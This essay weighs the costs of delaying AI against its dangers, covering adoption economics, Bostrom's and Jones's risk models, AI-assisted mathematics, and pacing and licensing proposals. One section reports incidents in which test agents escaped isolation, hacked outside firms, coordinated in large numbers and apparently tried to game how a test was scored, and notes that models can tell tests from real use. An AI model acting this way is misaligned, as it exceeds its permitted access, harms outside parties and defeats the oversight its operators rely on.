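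A company can buy AI software more easily than it can learn which jobs AI does well, who should check its work and what to do when it fails. In the British government's research, 71% of firms named a lack of identified uses as a barrier to adoption. An early adopter can start solving that problem while its rivals are still choosing a supplier.

Experience of this kind can give a firm a large advantage at first. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time total production doubled. If the same rule held for handling insurance claims with AI, a firm that had handled 8,000 claims would need about half as much labour per claim as one that had handled 1,000. But after each had handled another 8,000, the early firm would need only 17% less labour per claim. Its advantage lasts only if it keeps growing faster than its rival,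 or if its experience leads to changes that the rival can't see or copy.

Skills with AI also go out of date when a new model arrives. And they spread between firms, because employees change jobs and consultants sell what they learned from one client to the next. The British government wants to speed up this spread. It cites evidence that businesses learn best from their peers, and its advisers propose a shared library of AI uses and demonstration factories that other firms can learn from. If this works, the country will benefit and firms will gain less from adopting AI first.

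Data could give an early firm a more durable advantage. When customers use its AI service, they reveal its mistakes. The firm uses their corrections to improve the service, which attracts more customers and brings in more corrections. A late firm has fewer customers, so it learns more slowly. This keeps the late firm behind only if it cannot buy or replace the data, and if more data keeps improving the service in ways customers notice.

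The second condition often fails. In simple statistical problems, a firm needs four times as much data to halve its error. Cutting a fraud detector's errors from 10% to 5% might win customers, but few would change banks over a cut from 0.2% to 0.1%. A late adopter may also have better data. An old bank with forty years of loan records can be slow to use AI and still know more about bad loans than a new rival.

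Losing skilled staff is usually a weaker threat. Ambitious programmers may leave a company that won't let them use modern tools, which slows the company further. Better tools and higher pay can often win them back, so the damage lasts only if such people are very scarce or the company can no longer afford them. Early adopters that replace junior staff with AI may also run short of experienced people in ten years, which is partly why the British advisers want to protect entry-level jobs.

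Slow adopters risk the most in markets where the leader takes most of the profit. A marketplace with many buyers attracts sellers, who attract more buyers. Software is also expensive to write but cheap to copy, so the company with the most customers can spend the most on improving it. If customers find it difficult to move their records or habits elsewhere, a rival with an equally good product may never win them. But the first company to start doesn't always become the leader before the market settles. Google, for example, entered internet search late and still came to lead it.

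This last danger is serious for companies that sell AI products or run online platforms. It matters much less for dentists, builders and hotels, because most of them compete with a few others nearby. A dentist who adopts AI three years late may earn less during those years, but she is unlikely to lose most of her patients to a single distant competitor.

### What executives fear

Risk managers worry about adopting AI too slowly as well as too hastily. Miscalculated AI strategy ranked third among emerging risks in a Gartner survey, according to DIGIT's *AI Strategy Miscalculations Among Top Emerging Business Risks* (4 November 2026). Miscalculation here means making big decisions based on benefits that arrive late, turn out smaller than expected or never come. Displacement by competitors that use AI better ranked fourth, according to Help Net Security's *Companies going all in on AI could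 see their strategy backfire*. Both risks were new to the list.

Gartner's survey does not show that executives consider haste worse than delay. The two risks ranked next to each other on a composite score, and a company can miscalculate by doing too little as well as too much. Gartner also sells advice on AI strategy, so it benefits if clients worry about either risk. Two other well-known risk surveys used different questions and respondents.

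| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Where AI ranked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gartner, November 2026 | 308 risk managers, auditors and senior executives | Emerging risks to companies | Miscalculated strategy 3rd, displacement by rivals 4th |
| Allianz Risk Barometer, January 2026 | More than 3,300 risk specialists, including insurers, brokers and their clients | The most important risks to business | AI 2nd, after cyber incidents |
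| World Economic Forum, *Global Risks Report*, January 2026 | More than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and charities | The severity of risks to the world | Harmful effects of AI 30th over two years, 5th over ten |

Only Gartner's ranking has a separate entry for losing to rivals that use AI better. Allianz's AI category combines trouble installing the technology, legal liability and false information, so a manager who chose it may have been worried about the technology itself rather than about competitors. The experts in the World Economic Forum's survey rated the harm AI could do to the world, and one firm losing customers to another hardly counts as a global risk. AI's high position in the Allianz and World Economic Forum surveys is therefore weak evidence that business leaders fear adopting it too slowly.

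Chief executives' statements about their spending are better evidence. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, published in May 2025, 64% said the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return, yet 37% said it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow". IBM sells AI and advice about it, but these answers aren't especially flattering to its products.

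Boards seem to want even more speed. In a 2026 Gartner survey of board members, 64% said organisations should take greater technology risk to deliver value to shareholders. Finance chiefs had less to celebrate. In another Gartner survey that year, only 17% said that more than half of their AI projects had produced measurable revenue growth or savings. (The other 83% may include companies where one success paid for several failures.)

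Fear of falling behind can spread even when nobody has good evidence. Suppose three retailers each run a small trial of an AI system. The first gets a promising result and buys it. The second gets a mixed result but sees that the first has bought the system and buys it too. The third gets a bad result, but because two competitors have bought the system, it decides that its own trial must have been wrong and also buys. A fourth retailer then counts the three purchases as three good results, although only one trial went well and that may have been luck.

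## The case that delay leaves major problems unsolved

Some people who want AI to advance quickly care little about which country or company leads. They think delay mainly harms people with diseases that a more capable AI could cure. If they are right, delay harms people in every country, including the one that leads in AI.

### How AI might save lives

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, makes the harshest version of this claim. In June 2023 he called AI development a "moral obligation" to our children and the future (SiliconANGLE, 2023). That October, he wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing AI that could have saved people is "a form of murder" (Andreessen, 2023). His examples included deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

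Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI could end. He gives no estimate of those lives, so his claim that holding back a cure is murder covers only the deaths caused by delay. If holding back a cure is murder, releasing a machine that kills people must be at least as bad.

Andreessen doesn't explain how AI would find the cures, but Amodei does in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, who worked in biology before he ran Anthropic, thinks the field advances mainly through rare discoveries of new tools and techniques. He guesses that scientists make about one such discovery a year, and that these account for more than half of progress in biology. One example is CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that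 it could edit genes. A cleverer researcher might have seen this much sooner.

Amodei imagines AI systems that do the whole job of a biologist, including planning experiments and directing the robots or people who carry them out. He thinks they could make discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts they could do 100 years of work in one year, because cells take days to grow and animal experiments take months. McCarty summarises the forecast in *Levers for Biological Progress*, writing that doctors could prevent or treat nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminate most cancers.

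Amodei admits that he is guessing. CRISPR shows that scientists can overlook a good idea for decades, but it doesn't show that he is right to think hundreds more remain to be found.

### The arithmetic of a year's delay

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths but might also cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. Delaying it by a year would then mean 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. If safety researchers used the year to cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, they would save 82 million lives on average, more than the delay would lose. The break-even reduction is 60 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points.

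The same test shows how long to wait. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and each year of safety work removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. The first year cuts the chance by 1 point, the second by 0.9 and the third by 0.8, so all three are worth the wait. The fourth year roughly breaks even, and the fifth costs more lives than it saves. If the chance is only 0.5% to begin with, even a year that removed the whole risk would not be worth it. (Estimates of the real chance differ enormously.)

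Superintelligence would probably not prevent every death. The less it could help the sick, the less harm a delay would do, and the smaller the safety gain needed to justify it.

| Share of deaths that superintelligence would prevent | Lives that a year's delay costs | Cut in the chance of catastrophe that justifies the delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 60 million | 0.73 points |
| Half | 30 million | 0.37 points |
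| One in ten | 6 million | 0.07 points |

These figures also treat all deaths as equal losses, which makes sense only if the people AI saves would then live about as long as everyone else. Suppose instead that a cure gives the average patient ten more years, while a catastrophe takes 40 years from the average person. A year's delay would then be justified if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points, even if AI could treat everyone who would otherwise die.

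So far the calculation counts only people now alive. Suppose 100 people will live in the future for each person alive today, unless a catastrophe prevents it. If their lives count equally, cutting the risk by 0.007 percentage points, or about one chance in 14,000, is enough to justify the delay. Nick Bostrom took this argument much further in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), arguing that civilisation could last so long and spread so far that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Those who reject this conclusion often say that nobody is worse off for never having been born.

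### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom returned to the question and counted only people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will probably die soon without it. He argues that everyone is in a similar position, because age and disease will kill us all if nothing changes.

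He supposes that the average person has 40 years left and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year, and at that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average. Even with a 97% chance of immediate death, average remaining life would be 3% of 1,400 years, or 42 years, slightly more than 40. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%.

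That comparison is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If people can wait for it to become safer, a much smaller risk justifies some delay. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these waits, which assume that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| What the calculation assumes | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
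| All years of life count equally | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Years count for less the later they come, by 3% a year | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| As in the row above, and life becomes twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| As in the row above, but extra years are worth less and less | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

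The wait is shorter if safety work goes very well, because the danger soon passes, and usually also if it goes very badly, because waiting achieves little.

Some of these waits are probably too short. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives them an average of 40 more years. The true figure is about 0.7%, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged, so far fewer people would die during a year's delay now than in his model. With the true death rate in his formula, the eight-month wait in the top row becomes more than eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since death rates will rise as today's population ages, but it is probably closer to right than eight months.

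Bostrom also thinks the timing of a delay matters, because he expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to test. Under many combinations of assumptions, he would therefore develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks a pause that comes too early or that governments design badly could do harm, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes. His plan assumes that a developer will be willing to stop just when the system is ready to sell, and that the finished system is safe to keep in a laboratory during testing.

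The best date to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old should accept a year's delay if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 0.07 percentage points. A patient with a 50% chance of dying this year would need a cut of about 50 percentage points. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner. But unlike surgery on a consenting patient, the launch would also endanger everyone who preferred to wait.

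In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65, though by Bostrom's reasoning a man his age has more to gain from haste than most people. The label "accelerationism" is slightly unfair, since Bostrom recommends a pause near the end and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

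In an earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But he found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. An ageing executive with the power to launch AGI might therefore do so too early for everyone else.

### How much risk is economic growth worth?

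Delay would also postpone economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth.

In Jones's simplest model, society can run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up". He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that year of life is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% the AI adds, so society should run it. At a 2% risk the loss is 12%, and society should switch the AI off immediately.

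As people grow richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. If the AI has a 1% risk of killing them, they should stop it once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. The timing depends on how fast the value of extra consumption declines.

If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being, which economists call log utility, then society should run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time.

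Many economists think the value of extra consumption declines faster than that. They measure the rate of decline with γ, which is 1 for log utility. If γ is 2 and an average American life today scores 6 for well-being, doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Under these assumptions, society should stop the AI after about four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

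Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society either adopts the AI and faces the whole risk at once or never adopts it. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that people should accept.

| How fast the value of extra consumption declines | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About as in log utility (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
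| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If AI only makes people richer, the risk they should accept depends heavily on γ. If it also halves the death rate, they should accept a risk of more than 25% in every row of the table. In the talk *A.I. & Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) jokes that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people who already live well still want more years to enjoy it. The case for hurrying therefore rests much more on medicine than on wealth.

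Giving future people more weight can raise the risk Jones finds acceptable, to above 90% when AI halves the death rate. This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because Jones compares using the AI with never using it, in which case future people would never get the longer lives. If society can wait and use a safer AI later, future people get longer lives at less risk. Jones notes that it may be best to delay for as long as the risk can still fall.

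A company may also hurry more than Jones's calculation would justify, because its owners receive much of the profit from a successful launch while the whole world shares the danger.

### What AI had solved by December 2026

The most impressive scientific results from AI so far are in mathematics. A mathematician doesn't have to wait for cells to grow, and a computer can often check the answer.

The best-known example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers become rarer along the number line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check each step of a proof. The next day independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had found every step valid, according to Understanding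 AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Those programs can't check whether the code states the real Riemann hypothesis or something subtly different. As of late November, nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported confirming that it states the real one, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was nevertheless 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, won't consider paying until at least two years after publication, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

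OpenAI announced on 8 September that its AI had solved another of the institute's prize problems. This one asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to describe how liquids and gases move, can break down. Mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct but have learned very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). An academic who works with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

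Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result in November. They say the equations allow a calm fluid to reach infinite speed without any outside force. As of late November, they had not released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on, so the result was still unconfirmed.

On 6 October OpenAI published more than 350 further mathematical findings. One was a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which a Rutgers professor thought would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. But OpenAI later had to correct or withdraw some of the papers, according to Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*. There was already good reason to wait for outside checks. A year earlier, an OpenAI manager had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced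 a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that it had only found solutions others had already published.

The harm from delay depends on how much sooner results come because of AI. For the two famous problems, the difference may be small. Human mathematicians were already closing in on Navier–Stokes. A draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, became public on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. The draft was incomplete, but his former supervisor called it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. If Masullo's proof holds up, Claude may have saved mathematicians only some months. The hundreds of smaller findings are better evidence that AI speeds up mathematics, because no human mathematician works at nearly that rate.

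AI has done less in biology and medicine. Its clearest success is still AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2020 independent judges compared its predictions with shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and found many of them about as accurate as the measurements. Two of its creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. A more recent claim, that Claude helped discover an enzyme system, is disputed and shouldn't yet count as verified.

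The company Insilico used AI to design a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and in 2025 it published a trial of 71 patients. Those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost some. The result is encouraging, but the trial was far too small and short to show that the drug prolongs life. Nobody has yet shown that AI can noticeably reduce the world's 60 million annual deaths.

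### Getting cures to patients

After AI finds a cure, doctors have to test it, factories have to make it and somebody has to pay for it. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis for more than seventy years, yet it still kills over a million people a year, mostly in poorer countries. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take time to spread around the world.

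Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect a benefit. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and he thinks AI could get many drugs through in about a year each. This is plausible for infections but harder to believe for ageing, where researchers may need decades to learn whether a drug adds decades to people's lives. Bostrom's 1,400 years depend on a cure for ageing.

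Still, slow trials weaken the argument less than they seem to. Suppose every cure takes ten years to reach patients. If superintelligence arrives in 2035 instead of 2034, its cures reach patients in 2045 instead of 2044. The delay still leads to a year of deaths that the cures would have prevented, but in 2044 rather than 2034. Fewer people die because of the delay if governments use the extra year to prepare trials and factories, or if ordinary research would have found some of the cures anyway.

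Narrower systems might also find many of the cures. AlphaFold advanced biology though it could do little except predict the shapes of molecules. If such tools could prevent half of all deaths, delaying superintelligence would allow only the other half, and a year's delay would be justified if it cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.37 percentage points. Bostrom agrees that a medical breakthrough of this kind would make waiting much less harmful. He calculates that if doctors could soon slow age-related decline by 90%, 50 years of further safety work would carry less risk of death than ten years of waiting does now.

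Amodei would answer that the largest gains come from AI that can do everything a biologist does, rather than from better tools for analysing data. Nobody knows how far narrower tools can go, but governments can encourage them in the meantime without speeding up work on superintelligence.

### Who has to be first

Even if the world should hurry, that doesn't mean any one country or company must win. A patient in Boston benefits from a cure discovered in Shanghai if she can buy it. In his paper, Bostrom sets aside the question of who should lead, although he notes that the leading country's citizens might benefit more than others.

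If American companies stopped work and Chinese rivals six months behind continued at the same speed, superintelligence would arrive six months later. Even if superintelligence could prevent every death, the delay would lead to at most about 30 million deaths. Those deaths would result from the later arrival rather than from America losing first place, so the number would be the same if both countries were six months late, whichever came first.

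Who leads could still affect patients. A government might keep a cure for its own citizens for a while, or a company might charge more than poor countries can pay. A careful leader could also use its head start for safety work before a rival caught up, which Bostrom considers one of the better kinds of pause. These are good reasons to care who leads, but they concern how the leader behaves, and a reckless leader would be worse for patients than a careful one that arrived a little later.

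People who oppose delay because it leaves major problems unsolved should also want the rest of the world to move quickly. Limits on chip sales to China probably slow AI research there, along with any cures Chinese laboratories might find first. Amodei supports those limits anyway, so he accepts some slower progress because he fears a Chinese lead more.

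## The case that the technology is the greater danger

People who consider AI itself the greater danger accept that falling behind can do harm. But they argue that an AI system that escapes control, or helps a terrorist make a virus, would harm the country that built it along with everyone else. In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including some laboratory heads, endorsed a version of this view, though their companies still build frontier models.

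### Why winning might not protect the winner

Amodei worries about losing control of AI systems, their misuse in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. A lead in AI gives only limited protection against any of these.

Loss of control means AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. The leader runs the most capable systems first, so it cannot learn from anyone else's accidents. A virus made with a model's help would cross borders whichever country trained the model, and if the model is open-weight, its developer cannot recall it. A rich leader may also have the most to lose from cyberattacks, because so much of its economy runs on computers.

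Economic disruption could reach the leader early too, if its companies adopt the best models quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warned that AI may cause lasting job losses whatever companies and governments do, because it can replace human thinking in general. The next month, according to CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026), more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates warned of a change that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution.

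Some of this damage would be easier to repair than the rest. Governments can support people who lose their jobs, and companies can usually rebuild their systems after a cyberattack. But nobody can undo a pandemic, or switch off an AI that has found a way to prevent shutdown. The claim that AI is a greater danger than falling behind therefore rests mostly on biological risks and loss of control.

One careful company isn't enough to prevent a disaster. Suppose five companies build similar models, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster that harms everyone. The chance of at least one disaster is 4.9% a year. If the leader removes its own risk completely and the others change nothing, the chance is still 3.9%.

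A lead in AI gives a country a little protection, but it can't protect the country from a failure of its own most advanced system. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. For example, a leader might find a vaccine or repair a software flaw before an attacker could strike.

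### The July attack and other incidents

Before the summer of 2026, the evidence for loss of control came mostly from theory and small experiments. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, though they were improving.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not asked them to attack it. They also breached a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own test until days later, according to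 Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. Early reports had assumed that the agents wanted the answers.

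Other companies had milder failures. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests since April, and that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month, OpenAI reported that its agents had probed American government websites (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026).

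These incidents show that AI agents can attack targets their operators never chose, and that a leading laboratory can fail to notice. They are weaker evidence about AI in ordinary use, because the July agents had been told to hack something as part of a test. An agent that books hotels may never do anything similar. The companies also run huge numbers of tests, so a handful of break-ins is little evidence of how often agents misbehave.

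Amodei admits that the July attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he worries about a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities. In September he thought that within six to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This would happen only if the agents' abilities grew quickly while their faults persisted and defences failed to keep up. Hugging Face's defences worked in July, though against weaker agents. Nobody can check the forecast yet, because it covers March to September 2027.

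### What pacing means

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Its signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they want the means to slow down later and are not calling for a slowdown now.

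Even the later slowdown may be modest. Dean Ball, a signatory quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says he and most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's". They fear that AI research will speed up sharply once AI does most of it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more strictly, as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country or the world.

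On 4 September, the politicians who led the drafting of three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a pacing framework, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

Eight days later, Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. He thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers could use a slowdown to study and correct those faults. He believes an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

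The Anthropic co-founder's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the access of an employee. The public now mostly has to take a company's word for how it trains its models. Evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows its stated practices (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own.

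Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Each could then slow down without losing ground to the others. Some of these agreements are legally difficult for competitors to make, so governments would have to help. Finally, democracies would seek verifiable agreements with China and other authoritarian states while continuing to restrict their access to advanced chips.

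### Five principles for a law

By 30 November, Amodei was calling for binding legislation. California, New York and Illinois already had laws to make AI developers more open about their safety procedures, and Anthropic had supported them. His new proposals go much further. The table draws on summaries in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from the hostile opinion blog Hot Air.

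| Principle | What a frontier company would have to do | What would change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents | Scrutiny would start before the model exists |
| Testing and auditing | Let the government or licensed testers check for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control | The government could block the training, internal use or sale of a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
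| Embedded evaluators | Admit outsiders with access like an employee's | A company could no longer end their access when it liked |
| Speed limit | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | People would have time to study each model before it helps build the next |
| Pacing | Meet safety and security standards that rise with a model's capability | The government could block a model with inadequate safeguards even if it posed no imminent danger |

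In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block their release. He now wants it to be able to stop their training and internal use as well. The July attack supports this change. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to it.

The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement. In the earlier invented example, the first generation of AI needs 12 months of research and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Suppose the company must wait after each generation before starting the next. The table shows the month in which each generation arrives.

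| Waiting period | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22.5 |
| 14 days | 12 | 18.5 | 22 | 24 |
| 90 days | 12 | 21 | 27 | 31.5 |

A 90-day wait delays generation 4 by nine months and makes a runaway lead less likely. If a follower six months behind also waits, it has generation 2 rather than generation 1 when the leader reaches generation 4.

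But the 90-day wait still allows about four new generations a year once research becomes very fast. The real delay would also be shorter than in the table, because companies could keep using older models for research during the wait. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the example, that wait would delay generation 4 by six weeks.

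Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey every AI rule.

### A limit on superintelligence

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, hours after Amodei's essay. They argue that even an AI with exactly the right goals could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, though those limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Companies would also have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

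One proposal is to measure capability using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next word in a text, and a lower score is better. If a model gives the correct words in a three-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the reciprocal of their geometric mean (1/4). At the first capability threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its models do.

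Perplexity would be an awkward basis for a treaty or a law. Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could therefore make its systems much more capable without changing their perplexity score. Altman and Brockman also don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They rely on standards that the laboratories share, whereas Amodei gives those decisions to the government.

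### Those who want development stopped

Some people think pacing AI development does not go far enough. In October 2025 a group of AI scientists, politicians, religious leaders and celebrities called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

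Other critics doubt that Amodei's rules would work. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in them would stop AI progress "from dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think case-by-case approval will fail because nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some support to this worry, finding that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might behave well only while testers are watching.

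thezvi asks what people would do with superintelligence even if it were aligned. Many who oppose handing the future over to AI have no plan for avoiding it, he argues, and until somebody has one, trying to build superintelligence is "kind of insane".

Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, values the technology's benefits and believes that people can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei never explains why he thinks safe development is possible or how he would discover that it wasn't. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that every country joined. The answer would show whether Amodei objects mainly because of rivals or would want to continue even if they stopped too.

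### Is it a plan to keep competitors out?

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has the best-known explanation for Anthropic's warnings. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) reports that by August 2026 he was comparing a proposed federal testing body to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects models to wait for approval while China wins.

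Rules of this kind can favour large companies. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of the income of a company earning $50 billion and half the income of one earning $100 million. But a company that cannot afford to comply can hardly afford to train a frontier model, so the danger to competition depends on which models the law covers. Hot Air cites a claim that Anthropic circulated draft legislation covering any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Today's frontier models use about 10^27, so that law would also cover companies that use a hundredth as much computing power. If the claim is true, it is a good reason to raise the threshold, and California and New York already set theirs at 10^26.

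Sacks is also right that a slow regulator can cause delay without adding safety. Delaying a model for three months because the testers are busy does not make it safer. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by giving the testers enough staff and a deadline.

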